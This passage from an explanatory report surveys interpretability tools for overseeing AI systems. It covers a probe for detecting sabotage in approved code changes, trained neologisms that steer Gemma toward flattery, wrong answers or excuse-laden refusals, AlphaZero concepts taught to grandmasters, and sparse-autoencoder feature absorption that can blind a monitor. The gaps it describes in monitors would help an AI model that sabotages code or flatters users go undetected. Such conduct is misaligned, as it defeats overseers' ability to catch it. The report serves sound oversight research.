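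A team can test its own monitor without waiting for either. Suppose reviewers approved 50 code changes that later turned out to be sabotage. The team can mix them with 50 harmless changes that the same reviewers approved with equal confidence, then calculate the AUROC of its sabotage probe on all 100. A probe that had learned only what looks suspicious to reviewers would score about 0.5, because both groups looked fine to them. A score well above 0.5 would mean the probe detects something the reviewers missed, though the team should still check that it isn't a nuisance attribute, such as the length of the change. The test can include only sabotage that was eventually discovered, so it can't show how well the probe would do on sabotage that never is.

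## Adding concepts found inside the model

A sabotage probe that scored well on changes the reviewers had approved might be detecting something they have no word for. The team could describe it in existing words or coin a new one (a neologism). *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for new words. It divides concepts into those that only people have, those that only a machine has, and those that both have. For example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against Lee Sedol in 2016, and there may be a general idea behind the move that nobody has identified.

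They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of sentences fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". People who see that name may assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment and not look for cases where it differs. A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, is a reminder to check. Similarly, if a team gives the name "harassment unit" to a unit that responds to most harassment, reviewers will probably assume that it also responds to polite stalkers, even if it doesn't.

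A new word also has to be at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" is so broad that it conveys almost nothing. "Doomscrolling" lies in between, much like the basic-level words that Rosch and Mervis studied. A full record of an AI system's calculations is too detailed, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too general to help anyone control the system.

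### Training a new word

A language model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Hewitt and colleagues add an entry for a new word to the table and use the word in ordinary prompts. They pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one, then adjust the new word's embedding to make the preferred response more likely. All the model's other numbers stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

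They tried this on Google's Gemma model in three experiments. The first two taught the model a human concept:

- **Length.** Gemma never produced a response of the requested length when told to "ensure" that it had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. When a trained word replaced "ensure", many more responses complied.
- **Diversity.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and nearly always chose 5 or 7. After 100 tries it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. A word trained on varied answers from a stronger model made its guesses much more diverse.

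In the third experiment, the researchers instead tried to learn what Gemma itself counts as a good response. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely "not good". The training prompts had never negated the word, but Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores, so the word had captured part of Gemma's standard.

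The effect on scores was modest. Gemma gave the "good" responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2. Since it tends to give a 4, the 3.8 is not evidence that the word improved its answers.

### Asking a model what a new word means

In a later paper, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma 3 4B to describe the words it had learned. They trained one word for each of seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

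share of gap closed = (result − usual) / (examples − usual)

Gemma's answers usually had 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The trained word closed 98% of that gap.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, its list included "lack". This looked like a mistake, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap. The same request cut the median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

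The researchers used the same test for longer descriptions. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, Gemini turned the answers into an instruction, and the researchers put that instruction in the prompt instead of the word. A figure above 100% means the behaviour was more extreme than in the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
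| Refusal with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A description can pass this test and still be a bad definition. The examples of wrong answers were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description was an instruction for Gemma to give a random word or a string of characters, leave sentences unfinished and make spelling mistakes. Such responses are wrong, but a monitor that used this description would look for gibberish and miss fluent but false answers.

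The synonyms also seem to reflect the word that training started from. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for flattery began as a copy of the same word's embedding, and its synonyms were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". A team that wants to know what a new word means should train it from several starting points and distrust any description that appears only once. Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the researchers don't yet know under what conditions models will describe learned concepts.

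All seven concepts began as short English instructions, so none was a machine concept that people lacked. The closest was a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with this word and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt instead. For short answers, the examples worked better than the word.

Stronger models may not need a trained embedding. Given ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap on average over five concepts, compared with 46% for Gemma. A team that can't alter a vendor's model could define a new word this way. But these experiments measured how a word changes a model's own responses, while a monitor has to recognise the concept in another model's responses.

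### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People have learned concepts from a machine in at least one study. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network anyway, which gives some support to the idea that different minds converge on similar concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They selected them in three steps:

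1. **Finding candidates.** They took positions where a strong version of AlphaZero and a clearly weaker one preferred different moves. For each, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines.
2. **Checking that they can be taught.** They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new ones. This early version had to start out ignorant of the concept, choosing the final version's move less than 20% of the time. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
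3. **Checking that they are new.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles then tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

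| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for the concept, but two in the next four.

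Other attempts failed. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept of taking space on the board instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, then rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent could reply by trying to keep the extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

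Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Whole-number changes in puzzles solved that fit this pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

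The cause of the gain is uncertain too. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. They compared the lessons with training on random positions when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. A larger study could teach some players one concept and test them on another, which would separate learning the concept from learning AlphaZero's general style.

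Schut and colleagues never gave the players names for the concepts, and say they are hard to label without oversimplifying. So the study is some evidence that experts can learn a machine's concept from good examples alone. Chess players can also check whether a strange idea works by analysing the position, an advantage that most oversight lacks.

### Sparse autoencoders

The chess method needs a record of which lines the system preferred. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts from a model's activations alone, without labels. Given an activation x, it calculates the strength of thousands of features and then tries to rebuild x from them:

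f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make x̂ close to x while penalising using many features at once. Each feature that is active, or "fires", adds its own direction to the rebuilt activation. A researcher can read the passages where a feature fires most strongly and guess what they have in common.

The researcher also has to choose the number of features (the dictionary size) in advance, and this choice affects which concepts turn up. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the lists of features are incomplete and that features in large dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. In an example from related work, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A list of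 features is therefore not an inventory of the model's concepts, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task. Even dictionaries that perform equally well may contain different features, a problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses.

### Feature splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, as when "maths" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting does little harm if the team notices and counts both. Absorption is harder to notice, because a broad feature stays in the dictionary but stops firing on some of its cases.

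Suppose a model has one direction for harassment and another for threats, and every threat is harassment.

| Text | Features that fire without absorption | Features that fire with absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An insult | Harassment | Harassment |
| A threat | Harassment, threat | Threat |

With absorption, the threat feature's direction includes the harassment direction, so the autoencoder can rebuild the activation just as well with one feature as with two. The penalty on active features favours using one. An overseer who watches only the harassment feature would miss every threat, even though all the passages where that feature fires appear to be harassment.

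In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with artificial activations made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

They then studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it didn't fire on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" fired instead. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature eliminated most of that feature's effect on Gemma's spelling answer, which showed that it carried the first-letter information. This absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. Spelling has much tidier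 categories than misconduct, but oversight concepts also often include many narrow kinds under a broad one.

### How well written labels predict a feature

Tens of thousands of features are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. One model writes a label from passages where the feature fires. A second model uses only the label to predict whether the feature will fire on new passages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran this test five times on a Gemma dictionary with about 65,000 features. The average score was 0.839 out of 1, and it barely changed between runs.

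That is a respectable score, but it can hide important gaps. If threats made up one in 50 test passages, a feature labelled "harassment" could miss all of them and score only 0.02 lower. A team should therefore test labels separately on rare and borderline cases, as it would for a probe.

Chanin audited five other measures of quality and found that two should not be used. One of them tests whether removing features can break an accidental link between concepts, such as profession and gender. An overseer worried about nuisance attributes would want to know something similar, but in some settings the measure's score fell as the autoencoder received more training. The most reliable measure used 113 labelled datasets, on which classifiers were right 76% of the time using one feature and 80% using five.

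### Probes for known concepts, features for unknown ones

A team needs labelled examples to choose the right feature for a known concept, and it could use those examples to train a probe on the full activations instead. In the spelling experiment, no sparse autoencoder's feature performed as well as a linear probe. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may be less effective for known concepts, but argues that they are especially good at finding unknown ones. For example, a researcher could use an autoencoder to look for an unsuspected property that biases a model's output.

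Research in 2026 hasn't overturned this division of labour. Chanin still says the quality of autoencoders relative to supervised methods is in question. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to unusually large activations as another source of error. Autoencoders look more promising for steering a model's behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines, which had done better in an earlier benchmark. But a feature that steers well may not make a good alarm, because an alarm has to respond to nearly every relevant case and to little else.

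For now, a sensible approach is to search with an autoencoder and monitor with a probe. Suppose a company has 200 coding-agent runs that ended badly and 2,000 that didn't. It could look for features that fire more often in the bad runs, then read passages where each one fires strongly, weakly and not at all. If a pattern emerges, the company can write a provisional definition and have people label fresh cases without seeing the feature's scores. If the labelers agree, it can train a probe on their labels. It should also look for the pattern in new runs, because among thousands of features, some will differ between the groups by chance.

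### Objections to new words

Many people will doubt that we need new words, since we can describe unfamiliar things by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, we would have no "houseboat". Their later results give the objection more support, since long descriptions worked nearly as well as trained words on average. Descriptions did worst for frequent use of "like", but only because the right one wasn't found. The researchers had created the training examples with a plain English instruction of a dozen words.

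In oversight, a short name lets people refer to a concept easily, while a description specifies what it means. Cisco's reviewers can say "harassment" in a meeting because a document of more than 300 lines defines the term. A new word could work the same way if it had a definition and examples. Without them, annotators would only have one more term to interpret differently.

Another objection is that a word isn't shared until many people have learned it, which could take a lot of work. In the chess study, some of the world's best players studied worked solutions and still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles. Each player also learned a different set of concepts, so we can't tell from the results whether two people would take the same idea from the same examples. A trained embedding is similarly limited because it works only in the model it was trained for.

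People do learn new words when they need them, though. "Phishing" was once a new word, and most office workers now have some idea of what it means. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word should name something just beyond what people already understand, which would rule out many machine concepts. A team can test a new word by teaching it to a few annotators separately and measuring their agreement on new cases. If they agree no better than they did with an existing word, the new one isn't worth teaching.

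A concept that people can learn may still have little or no effect on what the model does, like many of the features that matched the truth probe of Tiwari and colleagues. In the preprint of the chess study, Schut and colleagues checked for this by strengthening directions for known strategic themes in AlphaZero, which then solved more puzzles on those themes. Because that test used concepts people had already labelled, it is better evidence for the method than for the new concepts.

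Trained words need a different check. A word for flattery changes Gemma's behaviour because researchers trained it to, so its effect doesn't show that Gemma used the same concept before the training. To find out, a team would have to look for the concept in ordinary runs without the word and test the effect of removing the concept.
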